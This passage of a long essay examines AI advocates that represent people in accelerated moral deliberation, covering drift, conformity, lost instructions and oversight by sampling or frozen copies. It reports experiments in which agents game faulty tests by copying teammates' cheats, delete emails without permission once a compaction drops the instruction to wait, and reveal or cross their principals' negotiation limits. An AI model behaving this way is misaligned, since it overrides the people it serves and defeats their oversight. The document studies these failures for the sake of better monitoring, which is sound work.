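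Each time the emulation is restarted, someone has to decide what happens to the old copy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that deleting and replacing digital minds could create many beings that are psychologically mature but have existed only briefly, and that could have lived much longer. If dying young is a serious loss for someone with a long potential life, such minds have a strong claim to the resources they need to keep running.

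How bad it is to end a copy depends on whether the copy is a separate person. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is someone new or another instance of the original. If it is another instance, ending it after a week resembles losing a week's memories, because the principal carries on with everything else. That comparison becomes less convincing the longer a copy runs. After eight years, the copy has its own friends, opinions and plans. Running a single copy for that long involves only one ending, but that ending may be worse than any in the other arrangements.

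Storing the copies would lessen this problem. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer developers of the most advanced current AIs to save the full state of each instance when it stops, so that it could be revived later. They suggest that spending around 0.1% of the running budget on storage may be reasonable. A principal who did the same for weekly copies would have 429 stored versions of herself by the end of the month, and any that were later revived might need somewhere to live.

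### What the copy is owed

Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious. They also propose that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If so, the copy matters as much as the principal, who is asking someone to work for eight years to cover one month of her life.

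In their view, an AI that can give informed consent should not have to work without giving it, and it would be strange to require less for an emulation. The principal can consent before the scan, and the copy will remember consenting, but only the copy faces eight years of debate and perhaps deletion afterwards, so it may refuse. The principal can predict this fairly well by asking whether she would take the job herself. But if she underestimates how much she would change, she may also overestimate how long she would stay willing, and a copy that agreed at the start might want to leave in its third year.

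Consent may not be enough either. Bostrom and Shulman are especially worried about cases where someone has engineered the consent, or where an unusually compliant individual is copied into a huge exploited underclass. Consent would be easy to engineer in short-lived copies. If the principal saved her state on an evening when she felt keen on the project, all 429 copies would start out feeling the same way.

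The copy would also have interests that she doesn't share. A rule about animal experiments would affect them both about equally, but a group planning humanity's long-term future would have to decide what rights emulations have, who may copy them and who may switch them off. The copy would then be arguing in her name about its own fate. A lawyer with that kind of stake in a case would have to tell the client and might have to withdraw.

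If every copy counts as a person with a vote, the result of a vote depends on who can afford the most copies. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote in its present form. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates.

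Sharing one vote between a principal and her copy removes the incentive to make copies for their votes, but it works badly when the copy is her advocate. If each has half a vote, the halves cancel out whenever they disagree, so the principal loses her influence on the questions where the copy has changed its mind. If the copy only casts the principal's vote, a person with the same moral status as her spends eight years in politics without a vote of its own. The group could agree beforehand that copies cast their principals' votes during the session and get their own political rights afterwards. That would at least keep the session fair between principals, but the copies would have to wait for those rights until the group had already decided the questions that affect them most.

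Many of these claims would apply to an AI advocate too if it were conscious, and Bostrom and Shulman think it isn't obvious whether present systems are. An AI might find the role easier, because its designers could make it enjoy years of debate, while a copy has only the principal's patience. Bostrom and Shulman don't think it is generally wrong to give an AI particular motives, but they would avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its creation. They also have doubts about designing a mind so that it is sure to consent. Few people object when parents try to pass on their values by teaching and scolding, but many more would object if parents edited an embryo's genes to produce a particular disposition. A company that builds a willing advocate is doing something closer to the gene editing.

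## How an advocate's positions come to differ from its principal's

Whether her advocate is an AI or a copy of herself, the principal may open its daily report and find it arguing for something she opposes. Suppose that by the twentieth day of the session it supports a rule that would let laboratories cause fish severe pain while testing new painkillers. She is against the rule. At least four histories could explain the disagreement:

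| History | Principal on day 1 | Advocate on day 1 | Advocate on day 20 | Principal on day 20, once she hears its reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | Against | For | For | Against |
| Endorsed change | Against | Against | For | For |
| Drift | Against | Against | For | Against |
| The principal changed | For | For | For | Against |

The advocate may have been wrong about its principal from the start. For example, it may have concluded that she doesn't mind hurting fish because she said in her interview that she eats them. If she has always minded, correcting one line of its notes would solve the problem.

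Or another member may have pointed out that the painkillers are for farmed fish, so the tests would prevent far more pain than they cause. The principal hadn't thought of that, but she agrees when the advocate explains it, so this is an endorsed change.

An advocate might drift, for example, by starting to say that fish pain hardly counts after hearing hundreds of other advocates say so. Its principal asks for the argument behind the claim, finds it weak and still opposes the rule.

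Finally, she may have had no objection to the rule on day 1 but changed her mind on day 12 after watching a film of such an experiment. In that case, the advocate is still defending the view she held on day 1.

She needs to know which of these happened, because each calls for a different response. If she treats an endorsed change as drift, she discards a discovery. If she treats drift as a mistake in the notes, she corrects the notes and leaves the cause in place. Her own reaction is an imperfect test, because a persuasive enough advocate could talk her into accepting a bad reason, and she might reject a good one when she is tired.

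### Why the advocate has to be able to change

An advocate that could never change its positions would not drift, but it would keep any errors in its first notes and fall behind whenever its principal changed her mind. It would go on opposing the painkiller tests even after learning what they were for, though she would have dropped that opinion after a five-minute explanation. She joined the deliberation because some of her views might be mistaken, and an advocate with fixed positions would keep defending the mistaken ones.

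A good advocate may therefore move far from its principal's original position, and the distance alone is weak evidence of whether it still represents her. Most experiments measure this distance by giving an AI agent an opinion and checking later whether the agent still holds it. The person the agent represents is usually invented, so nobody can ask that person whether the change would have been welcome. These experiments are good evidence about what changes AI agents' opinions, but much weaker evidence about how often a principal would object.

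### The model's own opinions return

Fulay and colleagues found that models acting as trustees moved towards their own default opinions. A model instructed to hold somebody else's view can drift in the same way. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025), pairs of agents argued for five rounds on a set of 12 statements, including one on whether humans have free will. Each agent started with an assigned opinion between −2 and +2. In five of the six models, the two opinions moved closer together, usually settling near a shared point after the first exchange. That point was often close to the opinion the model gave when it hadn't been assigned one.

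This pull towards the default explained more of the movement than any other factor, including the other agent's opinion. It was weaker in the two more capable models, GPT-4o mini and a version of Grok 4.1, which also moved least overall.

Newer models behave less uniformly. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, the agents answered six survey questions, which gave a score from −1 to +1. In a control condition, they answered the same survey 20 times without discussion. In this control condition, the standard deviation of scores among Claude Opus 5 agents with a mixture of assigned opinions fell from 0.47 to 0.14, while among GPT-4.1 agents it rose to 0.60.

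However, when the researchers gave agents firmly committed personas, every agent in all five models tested this way stayed on its assigned side for all 20 rounds. A firmly worded mandate seems to work well at keeping an agent on its assigned side, as long as nobody argues against that side.

An advocate's manner can drift from its principal's, as can its opinions. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed assigned personas over 100 turns and found that sarcastic ones became less hostile and cold ones became warmer, approaching each model's usual style. A blunt principal could end up with a polite advocate, which might put her at a disadvantage in a negotiation.

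Long conversations can also move a model away from its default. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity in conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed close to their usual assistant persona when coding, but moved well away from it in therapy-style conversations and in philosophical ones about AI self-awareness. Moral debate is probably more like the philosophical conversations than the coding ones, so an advocate's views may move away from its model's default as well as towards it.

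### Following the group

Discussion changed how some of those committed personas behaved. Only 60% of Claude Opus 5 agents were still on their assigned side after 20 rounds, and their average movement rose from 0.26 to 0.51. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also drew closer together. The two camps stayed apart among GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents, but GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies moved from an average of 0.67 to 0.91. A moderate supporter would have ended up with an extreme advocate, even though the advocate never changed sides. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran each condition only three to five times, and every group consisted of copies of a single model.

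Some of that movement may have been a sensible response to good arguments. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, took the arguments away. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, told it which of two opinions each of the others supported, and asked which it supported itself. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, a single formula described the answers well:

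P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

P is the probability that the agent picks the first opinion. The group's balance, m, runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to +1, when everyone supports the first. The model's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. (The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.)

An agent with a slight leaning towards the first of two opinions (h = 0.1) and fairly strong conformity (β = 2) picks the first opinion 60% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 6% of the time when 90% of the group supports the second. A group of such agents can therefore stay stuck on an opinion that each of them leans against. De Marzo and colleagues found that this was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and for about 30% with ChatGPT.

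They also showed that temporary pressure can have permanent effects. In one run, they added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50, and the group's view stayed shifted after those agents were removed. On a different question, about renewable energy, the group returned to its original view even after 225 such agents had been added and removed. The agents in this experiment had no principal and no instructions, so an advocate with a firm mandate might resist better. But if an advocate changed sides because of how many agents held the other view, its principal would have good grounds to call that drift, especially if most of those agents were copies of one model.

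AI agents can also be persuaded. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 on moral dilemmas and political issues, and found that their stated beliefs and behaviour shifted as a conversation went on. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that neutral agents moved towards persistently biased ones, and moved further when the bias was stronger.

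In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to make ideas spread between AI agents by planting a belief in one of six agents working on a coding project. They then checked whether the others promoted it in their own notes. A passion for protecting whales spread through a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, but the belief that AI should dominate humans did not. Harmful ideas generally spread less, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. A principal might be pleased that her advocate defends whales, but object on learning that it picked up the concern from another agent.

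### Losing the instructions

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the window fills up, the software typically has the model summarize the text, deletes the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. A window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 English words, so an advocate reading all 21.6 million words of each day's debate would need to compact about 29 times a day.

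In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) counted what such summaries leave out. Their agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules, including one against using the internet. Although the prompt for each summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.65. The losses build up because each summary draws on the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule. Models differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

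Summaries are especially likely to drop prohibitions. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include the prohibitions. If the same happened to the specimen mandate, the advocate would probably remember that it was arguing for animals (clause 1) but forget that it may not vote for a changed view without asking (clause 4).

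Losing an instruction can change what an agent does. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

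A fairly easy remedy is to store users' constraints separately and add them back after each summary. When Wang and colleagues did this, more than 90% of the constraints survived, compared with 17% on average without it. The specimen mandate is only a few hundred words long, so the software could easily reinsert it after each summary. The software would also have to save everything the principal decides during the session, including her answers to the advocate's questions.

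Models can become less reliable at following instructions even when those instructions are still in their context. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds, possibly because the original prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text. In *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), models' accuracy in following a single constraint fell by more than 11% as conversations grew longer, and by over 40% when they had several to follow. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of conversation length, but its conversations ran for only four to ten user turns.

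Reminders won't always work, because models sometimes break rules they can still recite. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) tested models under pressure as they developed ideas within set constraints. By the fifth turn, Gemini Flash-Lite could still recall the constraints but violated them in 87% of runs. GPT-5.4's violation rate never rose above 21%.

### Agreeing too easily

An advocate may know exactly what its principal wants and still concede it to reach a deal. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studied pairs of agents that shared a stock of materials, such as wood and stone, and needed different mixtures for their private projects. The agents exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, neither agent earned anything. Each pair played four rounds, and there were 720 games.

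Every model could find the best division when working alone with full information, but pairs often missed it. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents requested equal amounts of a material, and about half of those rounds had a poor result. Agents also followed some opening proposals unchanged before learning what the other side needed. In 42% of the rounds where the stock ran out, at least one agent had abandoned an agreed plan.

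Showing each agent the other's projects nearly eliminated wasteful equal splits. But agents then stuck to an early plan, and the rate at which they repeated a poor division rose from 23% to 47%. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in bargaining in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents accurately worked out what the other side valued, yet the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers.

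A habit of splitting the difference is worse in moral argument than in trade. If one side wants no painful experiments on fish and the other wants 1,000 a year, the first side's advocate may see 500 as a fair compromise. The advocate's principal, who thinks each experiment is wrong, may still object to all 500.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the most direct test of an agent's faithfulness in negotiation. Its 1,764 scenarios include disputed bills and second-hand sales. In each, a simulated principal gives the agent private facts, a limit it must never cross, and a range in which it must ask before accepting. A scripted opponent bargains with the agent, sometimes using tricks, and exploits anything the agent reveals. A negotiation counts as a faithful success only if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaching its duties of loyalty, authority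 or confidentiality.

Seventeen open-weight models succeeded in between 6% and 75% of negotiations. A simple rule-based program managed 92%, so most of the scenarios were solvable. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The rates varied widely:

| Breach | Share of negotiations, by model |
|---|---|
| Accepting terms worse than the principal's limit | 1–26% |
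| Accepting terms or sharing a protected document without a required approval | 2–23% |
| Telling the opponent the principal's limit | 2–80% |

Revealing the limit to an opponent that exploits it greatly reduces the gain. When a sentence revealing the limit was added to the rule-based program's messages, the program's average gain fell from 70% of what was available to zero.

The benchmark also tests whether the agent adapts when the principal's position changes. In 30% of situations, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one. In a ten-turn negotiation, the new instruction was at most a few messages old.

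These models had at most about 120 billion parameters and ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current systems might do much better. Many of the breaches were also mistakes from the start rather than drift. Breaches are harder to see in moral deliberation. It is easy to check whether a price is over the limit, but people can disagree for years about whether a rule respects someone's view of animals.

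### Copying other agents' bad habits

An advocate can keep its principal's opinions and still pick up methods she would never allow. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected.

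When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat in the record after the system had accepted it, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Even after an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but that they may copy the method in the code even without it. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% did if it already had.

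Cheating could carry over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%, which supports restarting an advocate from time to time.

Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, but Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied more than its OpenAI rival. All the tasks were programming problems, where code either passes a test or fails it. The nearest equivalent in a deliberation might be an advocate that presents a moral claim as a scientific one and has it accepted by the chair. If Vaid's results also hold in deliberations,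 other advocates would soon do the same, even those whose mandates forbid deception.

### Opposing advocates built on one model

The causes described so far can affect any advocate. They are more serious if advocates for opposing principals run on the same model, because the advocates then err in the same direction.

Suppose that on a scale from 0 (no painful experiments) to 10 (no restrictions), the principal is at 1, her opponent is at 7, and the model's default is 6. An even compromise would be 4. If both advocates drift all the way to the default, they will agree on 6, so she will have given up five points and her opponent one. Both principals see two advocates that argued hard and reached agreement, and neither can tell that the model's default determined the result.

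*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) reports this kind of agreement among identical agents. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 nano discussed which shares to buy. When the randomness setting was low, a modest initial preference for American companies became a consensus within one or two rounds. Raising the randomness or mixing different agents weakened the effect.

Yao and colleagues also found that mixing models helped when goals conflicted sharply. A pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini achieved 80% of the best joint result, compared with 64% and 68% for same-model pairs. When goals were more compatible, a weaker model could worsen a stronger one's performance, though principals with compatible goals have less need of separate advocates.

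### A supplier with its own interests

Schneier and Sanders worried that a political proxy might lean towards the views of the company that built it. Brockers and colleagues showed that this would be technically easy. They trained five versions of one model on Telegram messages about climate change, using 725 messages for each level of opinion. The view that the model tended to return to shifted to match the messages it was trained on. An honest supplier could use the same method to anchor an advocate to its principal's views. The principal can't inspect the weights, so she would have trouble telling whether the建advocate had been anchored to her views or the company's.

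A supplier could have reasons to interfere with an advocate. The group might be deciding how to regulate AI companies, or the supplier might charge for computing time and profit from a longer debate. A supplier could also do harm by cutting costs. When Salle and colleagues had a smaller, cheaper model write the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's was largely unaffected. If cost-cutting made an advocate slightly worse at remembering its principal's instructions, she might never learn about it.

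One proposed remedy is a legal duty of loyalty. In American law, someone who acts on another person's behalf must act for that person's benefit, stay within the authority granted and keep confidences. Liu cites several scholars who want AI agents designed to meet such duties, including Aguirre and colleagues, who proposed "AI loyalty" in 2020. For an advocate, the duty would presumably fall on the supplier, since suing a program would achieve nothing. The supplier would have to disclose its interests and could not train the advocate to promote them.

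That would address deliberate favouritism better than the other causes of drift, because an advocate that is fully loyal to its principal can still follow a majority or lose track of an instruction. Telling a model to be loyal may not achieve much either. When Liu gave one model a checklist of its duties, its rate of faithful success did not change significantly. A software guard blocked nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop the model from revealing secrets in its messages.

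A duty of loyalty is also hard to apply when one company supplies the advocates for both sides. A law firm generally can't represent both parties in a lawsuit, because it can't put each client's interests above the other's. A strict duty of that kind might bar a supplier from serving opposing principals. With few suppliers of top models, some principals would then have to accept a weaker advocate.

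### How speed compounds small risks

Speed gives each of these causes more time to act. Suppose that on a given issue there is a 0.1% chance per subjective day that the advocate makes a lasting shift its principal would reject. If p is the daily chance and n the number of subjective days, the chance of at least one such shift is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, that comes to 9.5% after 100 subjective days, which is one calendar day in the worked example, and to 95% after 3,000. An advocate working at human speed for the same calendar month would have a risk of only 3%:

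| Daily risk | 30 days at human speed | 100 subjective days | 3,000 subjective days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | nearly 100% |

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the daily risk, and the experiments above lasted for at most a few dozen rounds or summaries, or about 100 turns. The formula also assumes that the days are independent and equally risky, which would make an advocate that has held firm for a year as likely to shift tomorrow as a new one.

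The daily risk probably isn't constant for real advocates. It may fall with time, since Brockers and colleagues found that most movement came in the first exchanges. If it started at 0.1% and halved every 100 subjective days, the total risk over the whole session would be only about 13%. But the risk could also rise, because lost instructions accumulate from one summary to the next and an agent that has copied one cheat is more likely to cheat again.

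The risk also grows with the number of issues. With ten separate issues, each at a daily risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one unwanted shift between one of the principal's daily visits and the next is 63%.

If the principal could find and undo every shift during her daily hour, the risk on each issue would start again from zero each day, and she would expect to find a shift on a given issue on about three of the 30 days. But she would have to spot each one among 2,400 hours of debate.

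## Checking an advocate in limited time

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic, *Project Deal* (2026), suggests that a principal who skips the record and judges her advocate by its results might not notice if it served her badly. In the experiment, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them.

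The experimenters ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People brought in and exchanged the goods from only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The stronger model got better prices. Across the four markets, the same item sold for an average of $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer. Those differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

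The owners hardly seemed to notice the difference between the models. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced which. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.345).

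A sample of 28 people is too small to prove that nobody could tell the difference. The true share who would prefer the stronger model's results could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. But even at the upper end, about one person in five would rank the weaker model's results higher. These people could also compare four outcomes side by side, whereas a principal sees only one session and has to imagine how a better advocate would have done.

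The traits an owner can easily see may also be the wrong ones to check. One participant asked for an agent that bargained like an exasperated cowboy and got a convincing one, but telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices. An advocate that sounded just like its principal could similarly reassure her while conceding everything she cared about.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), used a better test. Employees in six offices each gave away a book and, after a chat of about five minutes about their reading, sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and the experimenters compared this ranking with the agent's. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%, so the average agent put about 18 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. That is a good result from a five-minute chat, but someone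 who enjoyed the book they took home would never have suspected these errors. The markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about people, and much less because they traded badly.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor check on an advocate. The principal would learn more by writing down her own answer before seeing the advocate's, as the book-swappers did. The order matters because people tend to go along with an AI's recommendation. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with an AI agent. The experimenters randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts weren't necessarily wrong to follow the agent. But if most would have followed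 it either way, their agreement is weak evidence of what they would have chosen alone.

### Relying on users to make corrections

On Habermolt, a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, the users are responsible for catching mistakes. Low and colleagues explain that an agent, working from its written memory of the user, looks through the open discussions on a schedule the user sets. It joins those where it judges it knows the user well enough, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences for each. After reading everyone's opinions, it may propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user.

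The platform picks a winning statement by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs and, if the results form a cycle, gives least weight to the narrowest wins. Discussions have no rounds and no fixed end. When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider, so each user's ranking temporarily includes a placement that neither the user nor the agent chose.

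Opinions written from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic, though people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views anyway. The similarity between opinions written from memory shows up only across a whole discussion, so a user who read only her own agent's opinion might find it sensible without realising that other people's agents were writing much the same thing.

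Habermolt users can edit, rewrite or withdraw anything their agent has contributed. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agent wrote, or may never have checked it. Habermolt was also small and experimental, with 159 agents and 140 discussions, and people would probably check more carefully if a law depended on the result.

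The platform sends each user a weekly email about one thing their agent has done, to draw them back. A language model chooses the action by comparing every unreviewed one with the agent's memory and picking the one most likely to misrepresent the user. This uses a busy person's attention efficiently, but it can't catch a mistake in the memory itself. If the memory wrongly records that a user doesn't mind hurting fish, an opinion that repeats this will seem to represent the user correctly.

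Even when a user corrects the agent, the correction usually updates its memory but leaves its earlier contributions to similar discussions unchanged. The user would have to find and fix each one by hand, and a more active agent leaves more to fix. An advocate running at 100 times human speed could take thousands of positions before its principal found the faulty note in its memory, and other members would already have answered and built on those positions. Habermolt also doesn't record whether a user is fixing the agent's mistake or has changed their own mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which it is.

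A few users explained what their agents had got wrong, in 15 comments over 12 exchanges. About half of these followed an email that deliberately pointed people to risky actions, so they don't show how often mistakes happen. Some users toned down overly strong claims, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added considerations that the agent had ignored or asked for simpler language. The overstatement may come from the platform's instructions, which require agents to open with a clear claim and forbid words like "however". The specimen mandate records that its principal is "fairly confident" that saving many lives can justify a painful experiment, and a forceful advocate could easily omit "fairly".

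### Checking a random sample

Instead of waiting to notice something, the principal could check positions at random. Suppose that the advocate misstates her view in a fraction p of its positions. If she checks n of them, chosen at random, the chance that she finds nothing wrong is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 59, this is just under 5%. So if she checks 59 positions and finds no fault, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the positions are wrong. Stricter standards need far more checking:

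| To show that fewer than this share are wrong | Positions to check, all without a fault | Time at two minutes each | Subjective days that pass, at an hour a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 hour | 100 |
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours | 200 |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours | 10,000 |

The last row would take more than three whole sessions. But a longer debate doesn't need a larger sample. Fifty-nine positions are enough whether the advocate took 2,000 or two million, so a slow principal needs no more of her own time for this check than a fast principal would. The speed gap only makes the result older when she gets it, and the advocate may have changed since the sample.

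The table also assumes that she spends her whole hour on checking. Under clause 7 of the specimen mandate, questions and reports take 50 minutes of that hour, which leaves time to check five positions a day. At that rate, checking 59 positions takes 12 days, and she will have checked 150 by the end of the session. If all 150 are sound, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of positions were wrong over the whole session. A change in the last five days would be harder to find, because only 25 of the 150 checked positions come from that period.

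A good advocate that misstates just 1% of its positions still has a 45% chance of failing such a test by producing at least one fault among 59. The principal could decide beforehand to tolerate one fault, but she would then need to check 93 positions to support the same conclusion.

She also has to decide what counts as a fault. If she writes down her own answer first and counts every mismatch, even a perfect advocate will appear to have faults, since people often answer the same question differently two weeks later. If she reads the advocate's reasons first, she may agree too readily. A workable compromise is to answer first, read the reasons only where the two answers differ, and count a fault if she still disagrees. This takes extra time only for the mismatches, though a persuasive advocate might still convince her to accept some wrong answers.

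The principal has only two minutes to make a moral judgment. She can read about 476 words in that time, and fewer if she stops to think, so somebody has to cut each position down to a short extract. If the advocate chooses the extracts, it can make its positions look better than they were. The software that runs the session should record each position as the advocate takes it, and draw the sample and its surrounding text afterwards.

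Sampling is worst at finding a single disastrous act. If the advocate takes 10,000 positions and one of them is a vote to abolish every limit on animal experiments, a random sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including it, and a sample of 299 has a 3% chance. The principal should look at every important vote and agreement, and check only the speeches at random.

### Patrols and alarms

Legislatures have a similar problem in supervising government agencies. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished police-patrol oversight from fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress itself checks a sample of agencies' activities for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine agencies' decisions and complain about them, and responds to the complaints.

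Critics had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that members of Congress sensibly prefer alarms, which means responding to complaints. When members patrol, much of the conduct they examine has harmed nobody, and they may still miss violations that voters care about. Complaints direct them to conduct that someone cares enough to report.

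Besides random sampling, the principal would rely on warnings from people and advocates who follow the debate more closely than she can. For example, if her advocate has worked with another member's advocate to protect fish, and hers then votes for the painkiller tests, the other advocate could notice within minutes of its own time and send her a message. She would spend no time on this check until the message arrived.

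But the ally has to know what she believes in order to recognise a betrayal. She could publish clause 2 of her mandate, but opponents would then know exactly how far they could push her advocate. She could instead share it only with allies she trusts not to pass it on.

People also raise alarms only when they have something to gain. Members who benefit from her advocate's mistake will keep quiet about it. If many advocates run on one model and drift in the same direction, they may all treat the new position as normal. The owners in Project Deal who got worse prices didn't know it, so they would not have complained either. In McCubbins and Schwartz's account, organised groups such as unions and trade associations watch the agencies for Congress, but a private person may have no such group to watch her advocate.

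An opponent could also abuse the alarm by making false complaints. At five minutes each, 12 of them would use up her hour and leave no time to examine her advocate's real mistakes. The group could limit this by requiring the complainant to give up something for each complaint, perhaps one of their own principal's daily questions.

She could use a small patrol to test the alarm. If she keeps finding unreported faults in the five positions she checks at random each day, she knows the alarm isn't working and that her allies' silence means little.

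### Frozen copies and second advocates

A principal can also check an AI advocate in a way that is impossible with a member of parliament, by saving a copy of it at the start. Each time the working advocate takes a position, software puts the same question to the saved copy, and a disagreement between them shows that something has changed since the first day. The saved copy can keep up with the deliberation, so it can check every position and leave only the disagreements for the principal to review.

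The change may be a good one, so the software could ask the copy twice, before and after showing it the advocate's best short case for the change. It could then give priority to changes that the copy still rejects. This resembles having fresh copies of an emulated principal judge the veteran. But a frozen copy runs on the same model as the advocate, so a bad argument that persuaded the advocate will probably persuade the copy too.

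A second advocate can reveal errors that the first has had from the start. Another supplier could build it on a different model, from a separate interview, and keep it out of the debate. The principal would then examine the questions on which her two advocates disagree. If each gets 10% of yes-or-no positions wrong, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of positions and both be wrong on only 1%, where their agreement would hide the error.

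Now suppose that the two advocates have half their errors in common. They disagree on only 10% of positions and are both wrong on 5%, so the principal misses 50 errors in 1,000 positions. She sees fewer disagreements than before and may conclude that her advocates have improved. A low rate of disagreement is reassuring only if she has another reason to think the two make different mistakes.

AI advocates may share mistakes. In *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, summarising Anthropic's research on groups of agents, 冷眸 (2026) reports that agents built on one model behave similarly and tend to make the same key decisions. Using a different model may not prevent this. Some Habermolt users ran their own agents, presumably on a wider range of models, but those agents' opinions were as similar to one another (0.747) as those of the platform's agents.

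These checks respond differently to the four histories that can lead an advocate to disagree with its principal:

| What happened | Frozen copy | Second advocate | Principal's own random check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advocate was wrong from the start | Misses it, having the same mistake | Flags it, unless the second interview led to the same mistake | Finds it |
| The advocate changed for reasons she would accept | Flags it | Probably flags it | She approves it |
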